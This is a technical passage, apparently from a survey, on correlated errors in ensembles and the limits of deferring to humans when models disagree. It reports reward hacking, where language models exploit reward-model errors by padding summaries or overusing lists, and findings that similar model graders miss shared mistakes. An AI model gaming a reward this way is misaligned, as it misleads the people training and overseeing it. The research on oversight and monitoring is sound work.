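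A flexible network can learn almost any labels for unlabelled inputs, so training members to disagree can make them disagree even where the answer is clear. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, dealt with this problem in detecting new classes. They trained each member to give every input in an unlabelled batch of familiar and new classes the same label, with a different label for each member. If training continues too long, the members also disagree on the familiar images and wrongly flag many of them as new.

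The researchers' remedy is to stop training early. On familiar images, the arbitrary label usually contradicts many similar labelled examples, so the networks learn it late, and validation accuracy starts to fall when they do. In a test with five CIFAR-10 classes as familiar and the other five as new, this method wrongly flagged 43% of the familiar images when catching 95% of the new ones, compared with 61% for an ordinary ensemble.

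*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) trains a classifier to fit the known examples while disagreeing on a whole set of new inputs. A developer using this kind of test should also try it on new inputs of the same kind as the known examples. If disagreement is just as easy to produce on those, it isn't evidence of a problem.

Stopping training early can also prevent useful disagreement. If young camels are mislabeled as cows in both the training and validation data, training stops before any member learns to label them differently.

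## Ensembles that share a backbone or pretraining

Most of the ensembles described so far consist of networks that were each trained from random weights. This takes a lot of computation for large networks, so developers often have the members share a backbone or a pretrained starting point. Members with a shared backbone have most of their weights in common and differ only in small additions. Alternatively, each member starts as a copy of one network pretrained on a large general dataset and is then fine-tuned (trained further) on the task. Both approaches make the members more likely to make the same mistakes.

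### Members that share most of their weights

In BatchEnsemble, a method from 2020, the members share one weight matrix per layer, and each member has its own multiplier for every row and column. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate networks need 1,048,576 weights, while four BatchEnsemble members need 266,240.

This restricts how the members can differ. If a, b, c and d are the weights where two rows cross two columns, the ratio ad/(bc) is the same in every member, because the multipliers cancel out. Zamyatin and colleagues proved that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weight combinations available to separately trained networks. That doesn't prove that the members compute similar functions, so the researchers also measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between members' predictions, using 18-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10:

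| Test images | Deep ensemble | Random dropout of units | BatchEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.037 | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10, strongest distortion | 0.176 | 0.088 | 0.008 |
| House numbers | 0.277 | 0.122 | 0.010 |

BatchEnsemble correctly classified 93.8% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, about the same as a single network (94.1%) and below the deep ensemble (95.2%). Its inventors had reported better results, but with larger networks trained for at least three times as long. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale, and suggest measuring whether ensemble members differ more when the networks are larger.

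The members of a last-layer ensemble share everything except the final layer. Each member is a "head", a small classifier that receives the same features from the backbone. If the backbone is frozen and the heads are linear, the loss is convex, so the heads converge to nearly the same solution after long training. This is close to the case in which Dwaracherla and colleagues proved that different random seeds alone produce no diversity.

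In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026) compared two penalties meant to prevent this collapse. The first pushes the heads' weights towards right angles. On a small convolutional network, it raised the diversity of the weights from 0.04 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the variance between the heads' predictions was still only 0.2% of a deep ensemble's. The second discourages correlation between the heads' activations, and is used with a small extra layer in each head. It raised the variance to 42% of a deep ensemble's without lowering accuracy. Adding the layer without the penalty did not help.

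Different heads can't recover information that the shared backbone has discarded. If the backbone gives a camel lying down the same features as a cow, each head will give both animals the same prediction. Since the heads agree on cows, they will all label the camel a cow.

### Fine-tuning one pretrained network several times

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) found that the weights of separately fine-tuned members mostly stay close together, even though fine-tuning can change every weight. They fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet to classify chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick sketches, and trained others on the same tasks from random weights.

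The straight line between two fine-tuned networks had no loss barrier, so they lay in the same basin. Networks trained from scratch had a barrier between them even when they started from the same random weights. Pretraining therefore seems to matter more than the common starting point, which fits Frankle and colleagues' finding that copies of a network stay in one basin if they share enough early training. On photographs, the weights of two fine-tuned networks were 193 apart, compared with 815 for two networks trained from scratch.

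Two fine-tuned networks also had fewer images on which only one was wrong. Some of this is expected, because pretraining made the networks more accurate and left fewer errors to differ on. But Neyshabur and colleagues also looked at the misclassified images and found them very similar for both networks.

Ensembling can still help when the members share a basin. In Seligmann and colleagues' experiments, it improved image classifiers under real distribution shifts, even though most of the classifiers started from shared pretrained weights.

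### Reward models with different pretraining seeds

Measuring how much diversity shared pretraining removes requires repeating the pretraining, which few researchers can afford. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) did this for reward models in *Helping or Herding?*. A reward model scores a language model's responses by how much people would probably like them, and developers then train the language model to earn high scores. The language model can also earn high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors, which is called reward hacking. Training therefore causes a distribution shift towards responses that the reward model scores incorrectly.

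The researchers pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. This gave 25 reward models for every task and size, all about equally accurate on data similar to their training data. They then built ensembles of five models that differed either in pretraining seed or only in fine-tuning seed.

In one test, the reward models chose the best of several summaries of an online post, and a larger reward model judged whether the choice beat a summary from the original language model. With the largest members, the win rate was 85.3% for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds and 90% for one with different pretraining seeds. The ensemble that shared its pretraining therefore achieved less than half of the improvement of the one that did not. The pretraining seed also determined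 which sample of the text each model saw, so part of the second ensemble's advantage may come from different data.

Reward models with different pretraining also gave more varied scores to responses from the trained language model, and the variation grew during training. An ensemble can subtract the standard deviation of the scores from their average, which lowers the reward for responses whose scores vary widely. This method performed about as well as taking the plain average.

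Some errors survived in every ensemble because all the members made them. In the data on helpful responses, about 8% of the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against an ensemble with different pretraining seeds, the language model wrote about half of its answers as lists. Its summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Subtracting the standard deviation of the members' scores from their mean can't prevent this. If five members all give a needlessly long summary a score of 2, the standard deviation is 0 and the reward is still 2.

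Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes the responses into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a matching result for reward models that share a bias. As the ensemble grows, the language model trained against it converges to the one that is best for the biased average. Similarly, adding seeds to an ordinary ensemble does not remove a bias that all its members share.

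### Why disagreement may collapse in large models

Disagreement can also shrink when members share no weights at all. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, starts from what happens when each member is itself an ensemble. If single networks' predictions vary around their common average with variance v, the averages of groups of M networks vary with variance v/M. With large groups, the group averages are nearly identical, however much the networks inside each group disagree. In information terms,

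total disagreement = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups

Dividing an ensemble's networks into groups doesn't change their total disagreement, but the groups' predictions reveal only the disagreement between groups. Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of 1 to 12. As the groups grew, the disagreement between them on photographs of house numbers fell towards zero and became somewhat less useful for distinguishing those photographs from CIFAR-10 images.

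Kirsch hypothesizes that a large network is an implicit ensemble, because its layers average over many units that partly do the same job. An ensemble of large networks would then behave like an ensemble of ensembles. In tests with handwritten digits, ensemble members disagreed less as the networks became wider, both on digits and on pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch also extracted ten different subnetworks from one wide network, and they disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained wide networks.

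Kirsch acknowledges that this doesn't prove the explanation. Dern and colleagues' random-feature models support the explanation, since their predictions also become more similar as the models get wider. Kirsch also cites the theory of very wide networks, saying that every seed leads to the same function in the infinite-width limit. But in He and colleagues' formulas, the random starting functions leave some spread in the predictions at new inputs, so disagreement vanishes in that limit only if the networks' initial outputs are at or near zero.

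An ensemble whose members disagree less does not always give worse warnings. In the digit experiment, wider networks disagreed less but were slightly better at telling clothing from digits. A disagreement threshold chosen for small networks could still fail with large ones, because it would almost never flag an input.

### Language models from different makers

Language models from different companies don't share weights and usually don't share a pretraining run, so comparing them shows how much different origins reduce correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a public leaderboard, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. For each pair of models, it measured how often they chose the same option when both were wrong.

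To see how much agreement chance would produce, suppose a question has k options. If each of two mistaken models picks one of the k − 1 wrong options at random, they match with probability

(k − 1) × [1/(k − 1)]² = 1/(k − 1)

The HELM questions have four options, so two models that both answer incorrectly would choose the same wrong option 1/3 of the time if they picked at random. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which gives a chance rate of 1/9, and the average over all the Hugging Face questions is 12.7%.

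| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong option when both err | 60% | 42.3% |
| Expected from random wrong choices | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| Share of the possible excess over chance | 40% | 34% |

The leaderboards look quite different in the first row but similar after the correction for chance. That correction assumes models choose randomly among the wrong options, but some wrong options are more tempting than others. If three quarters of mistaken models choose one option and the rest split evenly between the other two, independent choices match 59% of the time. The 60% match rate could therefore arise without any direct connection between the models, but it would be just as much of a problem for a user who relies on their disagreement.

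A shared origin explains only part of the agreement. On HELM, after adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company gave the same answer to about 2 percentage points more of the questions that both got wrong. The increase was about 13 points for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, the increase was larger for a shared company (7 points) or architecture (8 points) than for accuracy (5 points). Models from different companies may also share an origin. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

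*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduced Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) to measure how similar models' mistakes are. CAPA corrects for accuracy, as Cohen's kappa does, but counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, so it can detect when models lean towards the same wrong option, even if they don't choose it. Using CAPA, the paper found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. It also found that models grading other models' answers gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. One reason is that a grader marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake.

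Choosing models from different families can lower the correlation of their errors without making shared errors much rarer. If two models accept a share p of false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, then

share of false claims that both accept = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each model has an error rate p of 20%, lowering the error correlation ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of cases that both models get wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the less closely related models are also slightly less accurate, so that p is 22%, the share falls only to 9.3%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* found a similar pattern using probes on the internal activity of 15 models. With one kind of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families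 (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With another kind of probe, the share was higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

### Nine judges and fifteen lawyers

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs of sentences, and the majority label counted as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the effective ensemble size was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the effective size above 2.6.

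A majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Picking the best model requires the right answers, which a user may not have. Keeping only the best model from each family did not help, leaving 1.93 effective votes. The two most correlated models, at 0.603, were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

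The nine models gave a unanimous answer on 319 pairs of sentences and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%, compared with roughly 0.02% if their errors had been independent. All nine were also wrong on another 22 pairs, for a total of 51, but there they split between the two wrong labels, so their disagreement was a warning sign. The unanimous errors made up only about a tenth of the majority's 280 errors. A panel worth two votes for accuracy can still disagree on most of its mistakes, but this one also disagreed on 68% of all the pairs.

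Kohli concludes that shared difficulty accounts for only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. But Kohli measures a question's difficulty by how much people disagreed on it, and sorts the questions into only three levels. A question can be easy for people and hard for every model, so the remaining 93% may still come from difficulty as the difficulty function defines it.

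*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. On average, 87% of the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option. This isn't directly comparable with the 60% on HELM, which is an average over pairs of models. If the 87% is the share that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model failed counts as 100%, and three failing models choosing at random among the wrong options would average 63%.

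The models' majority vote is easier to interpret. It was less accurate than the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so at least one model disagreed with nearly every wrong vote. Models of similar ability tended to give more similar answers than models from the same maker. For example, Claude Opus's answers were closer to Gemini's than to Claude Sonnet's.

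### Whether bad questions explain the agreement

Even a few errors in the answer key can distort the figures a great deal, because two models that both give the right answer to a wrongly keyed question are counted as making the same mistake. Suppose two models make independent errors, spread evenly over three wrong options, and the key is wrong for 3% of the questions. The table shows how often the models would appear to agree when both are marked wrong.

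| True error rate of each model | Correct key | 3% of the key wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33% | 40% |
| 10% | 33% | 73% |

The distortion is larger for accurate models because they make few real errors, so mistakes in the answer key account for a larger share of their measured errors. A faulty key alone could therefore produce the finding that better models make more similar mistakes. Studies that report this trend need to repeat the analysis on questions with carefully checked answers.

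Bad questions explain less of the other results. Among the ten hardest questions in the Colombian benchmark, the researchers found that one had a misprinted option, one was ambiguous and two referred to a document the models had not received. Leaving out all ten would raise the vote's accuracy from 84.3% to about 87% at most, still below the best model's 90.5% on the full set. In Kohli's experiment, the effective number of votes was still only 2.67 on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

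Human results also help distinguish flawed questions from those that are hard mainly for models. *Do Large Language Models have Shared Weaknesses in Medical Question Answering?* tested 16 models on 874 questions from Polish medical exams. The models' scores on individual questions correlated at 0.39 to 0.58 with each other, but at only 0.09 to 0.13 with human candidates' scores. A wrong answer key or a confusing question should have lowered the human scores too.

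The clearest evidence of shared error comes from a test that needs no answer key. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* presented models with pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. Up to 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and these contradictions were enough to establish at least 11%. The contradictions don't expose cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent and look the same as agreement on the truth.

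## What shared blind spots mean for deferring on disagreement

A system that acts when its ensemble members agree, and otherwise asks a person, prevents errors only if three premises hold:

1. Wherever some members are wrong, at least one other member is right.
2. That member's dissent shows in the output that the system monitors.
3. The person knows better than the ensemble.

In a shared blind spot no member is right, so there is no dissent to detect and the person never sees the input. (Members that make different mistakes also disagree, so the system can sometimes ask for help even when nobody in the ensemble is right.)

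A member can also disagree without changing the decision. Suppose four members give a label a probability of 0.99 and the fifth gives it 0.01. The average is 0.79, so a system that acts whenever the average is above 0.75 ignores the fifth member. With the same probabilities but 99 members against one, the average is 0.98. Comparing the members' chosen labels avoids this, but then a single mistaken member can make the system defer. The findings of Abe and colleagues suggest that a threshold chosen on familiar data may also let more errors through under distribution shift.

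Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, warn that a mentor who monitors an agent may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to a critical failure, even if the mentor would never accidentally cause that failure alone. This is a reason to have the person who receives a deferred case answer from scratch instead of approving the ensemble's answer. Answering from scratch won't help if the person makes the same mistake as the people who labelled the training data. For example, someone who mistakes young camels for cows will confirm the error that the networks learned from labellers who did the same.

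### When unanimity guarantees the right answer

Under strong assumptions, one can prove that somebody in the group is right. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies classifiers that may decline to answer. It assumes that the labels contain no noise and that the true labelling rule belongs to a known class of rules, F. The version space is the set of rules in F that label every training example correctly. The paper's strategy answers an input only if every rule in the version space gives it the same label. The true rule fits the examples, so it is in the version space, and any unanimous answer is therefore correct.

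They also proved that no strategy with this certainty can answer more inputs. When two rules fit the training data equally well but disagree on an input, any answer to that input is wrong under at least one of them.

How many inputs the strategy answers depends on the class. If F is finite and there are m training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

share of inputs answered ≥ 1 − [|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / m

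With 1,000 rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, the strategy answers at least 93% of inputs. An infinite class may allow no such guarantee. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, the points lie on two curves that bulge towards each other, and the rules are straight lines that separate them. A new point on a curve always sticks out slightly beyond the straight edges between the training points, so some line that fits all the training points puts it on the wrong side. The strategy therefore avoids errors only by never answering. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) describes later work showing that a property of the class, its star number, determines how much abstention is unavoidable when nothing is known about the distribution of inputs.

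The zero error rate holds for any distribution of inputs, but the bound on the share of inputs answered holds only for inputs like those in training. As long as the true rule stays the same, distribution shift could therefore cause more deferrals but no errors, which is how people hope a deep ensemble will behave.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a similar kind of learning for inputs that arrive one at a time and that an adversary may choose. The learner must either predict the output to within ε or decline to predict, in which case it observes the output, possibly with noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must never make an inaccurate prediction, and there must be a fixed limit on how often it declines. If the class F is finite and contains the true rule, and the observations have no noise, a simple algorithm declines at most |F| − 1 times. It predicts when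 all the remaining rules agree and declines when they differ, so each observed output eliminates at least one rule.

In their example, a bar has n regulars. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict from the guest list whether a fight will break out. With ten regulars there are 1,024 possible groups but only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so the algorithm declines to predict at most 89 times.

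Suppose the bar has two instigators, A and B, but every rule in the class allows only one. A comes alone and a fight breaks out, which leaves only the rules in which A is the instigator. When B then comes alone, every remaining rule predicts peace. Because of this shared blind spot, the algorithm also predicts peace and is wrong. Li and colleagues require the limit on how often the learner declines to predict to hold even when the true rule is missing from the class, but they don't require its predictions to be accurate in that case. Such a learner may ask less and less while it continues to make mistakes.

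Avoiding every mistake can also take many questions. Some rules require several yes-or-no conditions, chosen from n possible ones, to all hold. A learner that is allowed to guess can learn such a rule with at most n + 1 mistakes, but one that isn't allowed to guess can need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions, or about a million for n = 40.

### Deferring to a mentor

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) contains the theorem closest to deferring on disagreement. Its learner imitates a demonstrator and keeps a probability for each of many models of how the demonstrator chooses. The learner's probability of taking an action is the lowest that any of the leading models gives that action, and it asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If one leading model gives two actions 70% and 30%, and another gives them 40% and 60%, the learner takes the first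 action 40% of the time, takes the second 30% of the time, and asks the remaining 30% of the time.

A parameter α sets how improbable a model can be and still count as a leading one. If the class contains the true model and gives it prior probability w, the true model stays among the leading models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The theorem also bounds the learner's total questioning, which forces the probability of asking towards zero.

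Cohen and colleagues tested this on an invented travel agency that recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The learner had 531,441 models of the agent and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. It queried the agent an average of about 487 times over 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs. They concede that in many settings no class of models will contain the true demonstrator.

Cohen and Hutter's earlier agent learns from rewards and may hand any decision to a mentor. It assigns probabilities to world-models, which predict the results of actions, and the theorem assumes that the true one is among them. (A similar assumption covers the mentor's behaviour.) At each step:

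1. The agent takes the most probable world-models until they cover a share β of its belief.
2. It values each of its possible plans by the worst outcome that any of these models predicts, and picks the best plan by that standard.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world.
4. It defers if the mentor's result beats its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

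With probability 1, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it defers falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove a safety result for any event E that the world-models are complex enough to recognise:

P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w_E

Here w_E is the prior probability of a world-model that matches reality until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Before E happens, no observation can distinguish this model from the true one, so evidence cannot eliminate it. If β is high enough to include it, every plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either picks another plan or defers. If w_E is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be within 10⁻⁸ of 1. The agent doesn't need a description of the disaster, but the calculation is intractable for any rich set of world-models.

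### Why five networks do not inherit these guarantees

All these results depend on consulting a great many models, including improbable ones, but a deep ensemble has only a handful of members. If one in a thousand of the networks that a training recipe can produce is right about some input, an ensemble needs about 3,000 members for a 95% chance of including one that is right.

More training runs would eventually solve that problem, but not the bias in how training picks solutions. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the version space also contained rules based on the complex features, yet every network relied on the simplest feature. The assumption that the class contains the truth can therefore hold for an architecture even when no member of the ensemble comes near the truth.

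A single wrong label also breaks the guarantee. The true rule does not fit that label, so the version space excludes the true rule, and unanimous agreement among the remaining rules no longer guarantees a correct prediction. A wrong answer from the person has the same effect in Li and colleagues' learner.

El-Yaniv and Wiener consult the complete version space instead of a sample for straight-line rules, without listing the rules. They add the new input to the training set once with each label, and decline to answer if a line can fit the data in both cases. With a large neural network, this test would make the system defer on practically every new input, because the network can usually fit its training data plus one more example with either label.

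A deep ensemble that defers when its members disagree answers as often as it does only because training leaves out most of the networks that fit the data. This is often sensible, because some of those networks are absurd. But it means that unanimity partly reflects what the training procedure learns easily, and the data alone do not justify the answer.

In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener drop the assumption that the true rule is in the class. Under other technical conditions, their strategy matches the best rule in the class on the inputs it answers. This guarantee is much weaker, because that best rule may have the blind spot too.

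### A blind spot covering 8% of inputs

Suppose there are two possible labels and a blind spot covers 8% of inputs, where every member is wrong. On the other 92%, each member errs independently 13% of the time. The system acts only when all members agree. Five members are all right with probability 0.87⁵, or about 0.50, outside the blind spot, and the chance that all five are wrong there is negligible. Hence

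share of inputs acted on = 0.92 × 0.87⁵ + 0.08 ≈ 0.54

Of these actions, 0.08/0.54, or about 15%, are wrong.

| Members | Acts on | Asks about | Wrong among actions | Errors without warning, as a share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 54% | 46% | 15% | 8% |
| 10 | 31% | 69% | 26% | 8% |
| 20 | 14% | 86% | 58% | 8% |
| 50 | 8% | 92% | 99% | 8% |

Adding members beyond five makes an ensemble's unanimous answers less trustworthy. Each new member sometimes errs where the others are right, so the ensemble defers when it would have acted correctly, but the new member never disagrees in the blind spot. With 50 members, almost all the remaining unanimous answers are in the blind spot.

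The questions also prevent few errors. A majority vote of the five members, with no questions, would be wrong on 9.6% of inputs. Asking about 46% of inputs lowers this to 8% if the person is always right. Checking the majority's answer on a random 46% of inputs would lower it to 5.2%, because some of those inputs fall in the blind spot. If the person is wrong on more than about 3.6% of the questions, the unanimity rule does worse than the majority vote alone.

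Asking only when at least two of the five members dissent from the majority works much better here than the unanimity rule. The system then asks about 12% of inputs, and 8.1% of all inputs end in an error. Most of the questions under the unanimity rule come from one member erring alone, when the majority is right.

The example understates how useful it is to defer on disagreement because it assumes that errors outside the blind spot are independent. In real ensembles these errors overlap too, so the members disagree less often, and the majority is wrong more often when they do. The 8% would stay the same, though, regardless of the errors outside the blind spot.

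### Signals that do not rely on disagreement

A system can also ask when an input lies far from anything for which it has a trusted answer. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give this idea a formal basis. Their agent can ask a mentor and must avoid irreparable mistakes. They assume that the mentor's action for a similar input is nearly as good as the right one:

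loss in safety from copying the answer for x′ at x ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Safety here is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and L is a constant. If L is 0.1 and the nearest input with a known answer is 0.2 away, copying that answer adds at most 2 percentage points of risk.

Even this assumption is not enough in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid it with certainty. If the mentor's behaviour also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, they show that the rate of asking and the total extra risk compared with the mentor can both approach zero. This is a version of the truth-in-class assumption, but the agent doesn't need a prior distribution over possible worlds. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so any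 catastrophe that the mentor would cause remains possible.

The practical difficulty is choosing how to measure distance. Raw pixels are a poor guide to whether two photographs show the same thing, so developers usually measure distance between a network's internal features. Tangsali and colleagues did this in the car simulations by replacing a network's last layer with a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance in feature space. They note that if the earlier layers map an unfamiliar input to a region that training inputs already occupy, distance no longer shows that the input is unfamiliar. A blind spot can cause this. If a network classifies animals by their background, a cow on a beach may have almost the same features as a camel in the desert, so relying on the background both produces the wrong answer and makes the input look familiar.

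Some shared errors occur on inputs similar to the training data. In *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020) trained networks too small to fit the true function on 5,000 points from the curve y = x + sin(4x) + sin(13x). Ensembles, random dropout, and randomized priors with and without bootstrapping all failed to indicate where the smaller networks were wrong within the training range. With so much data, the networks agreed on the best fit their size allowed, which was still poor.

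A network that also predicted its own variance, σ², did identify these errors. Its loss for an error r is

r²/(2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

which is lowest when σ² = r². Where the network keeps missing by about 2, it therefore learns a variance of about 4. The method treats whatever the network cannot fit as noise. It cannot warn about a kind of input that is missing from the training data, or about labels that are wrong but easy to fit, because neither leaves an error for the variance to learn from.

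A second signal is worth adding if it flags blind-spot inputs more often than others. Suppose a distance measure flags 60% of the blind spot in the example and 5% of the other inputs on which the five members agree. Errors without warning would fall from 8% to 3.2%, but the system would defer on another 7% of inputs.

### Auditing unanimous answers

Unlike any such signal, checking unanimous cases at random requires no theory of where the blind spot is. The developer sends a random sample of the unanimous cases to a person, who ideally answers without seeing the ensemble's answer. In the example with five members, 15% of unanimous answers are wrong, so 20 audits would have a 96% chance of revealing at least one error.

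If the audits find nothing, they still limit how common the errors can be. When a share r of unanimous answers is wrong, n random audits all come out clean with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The largest r for which this is at least 5% is

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an audit of 300 cases finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is 0.99%. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases with no errors.

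The bound applies only to the mix of inputs that was sampled. Suppose the ensemble is always wrong on a type of scan that makes up 1 in 1,000 unanimous cases. An audit of 300 cases would contain no such scan 74% of the time. If a new scanner then made this type 1 in 20, the error rate would be at least 5%, although the networks had not changed and the audit was done correctly. The bound also doesn't carry over to small groups within the current inputs. If only 30 of the 300 audited scans came from children, the bound for children is 9.5%.

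If an auditor overlooks half of the errors, the bound doubles from about 1% to about 2%. An auditor who shares the ensemble's mistake will never find it. Even a 1% bound may be too weak when errors can't be undone, because at a 1% error rate the chance of at least one error in 100 independent actions is 63%.

*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) analysed a learning algorithm that makes random checks. Its setting resembles a system that defers, because the learner sees the correct label only when it declines to answer. The algorithm starts with N classifiers, each of which may answer or decline. It uses any classifier that it hasn't yet seen make a mistake, but with probability p it declines anyway to get the correct label. One of the N classifiers always declines, so it can never be wrong and is never ruled out. Agreement among all the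 others therefore does not exempt an input from the random checks.

At p = 1%, a faulty classifier makes 100 mistakes on average before a check catches one, and more than 300 about 5% of the time. Over T inputs, the algorithm asks about pT more questions than the best error-free classifier among the N. Gangrade and colleagues proved that this trade-off between mistakes and extra questions is essentially unavoidable. If the number of mistakes grows as T^μ, the number of extra questions must grow roughly as T^(1−μ).

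The guarantee doesn't require any classifier to be right everywhere, which makes it more realistic than the theorems about version spaces. But if five networks share a blind spot, the first error that a check finds there eliminates all five. The only classifier left is the one that always declines, so the developer has to replace the five networks with something better.

### Training on the errors that audits find

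The obvious replacement is the same ensemble, retrained on the correct answers that people have supplied. If those answers come only from inputs on which the members disagreed, none of them is from the blind spot. Suppose retraining on them lowers the error rate outside the blind spot from 13% to 2%. The five members now agree on 91% of inputs, and the question rate falls from 46% to 9%. The system has improved outside the blind spot, but 8% of all inputs still end in an error without warning, and the question rate doesn't reveal this.

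Audits supply a few of the missing examples. Out of 100,000 inputs in the original example, the members disagree on about 46,000 and agree on about 54,000. Auditing 1% of the unanimous cases gives about 540 answers, of which 80 correct an error in the blind spot. If the developer adds these answers and those for the 46,000 disagreements to the training set, the blind spot accounts for 0.17% of the new examples, compared with 8% of all inputs. Giving each audited case a weight of 100 restores the right proportions, but the 80 examples may still be too few to change what the networks learn. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's model, networks ignore the exceptions to a shortcut when these are rare enough. The networks could also memorize the 80 photographs and continue to misclassify others of the same kind.

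The audited errors may be more useful as clues. If most of the 80 are photographs of cows on sand, the developer can collect thousands more like them, or remove the backgrounds and retrain. This works only if the developer recognises the pattern, which is easier with cows than with subtle features of a medical scan.

Retraining also invalidates the earlier audit, because the 300 clean cases came from auditing the old networks and the new ones may have different blind spots. A new bound requires a new random sample. Reusing the old cases would be misleading if they are now in the training set, since the networks may have memorized the answers.
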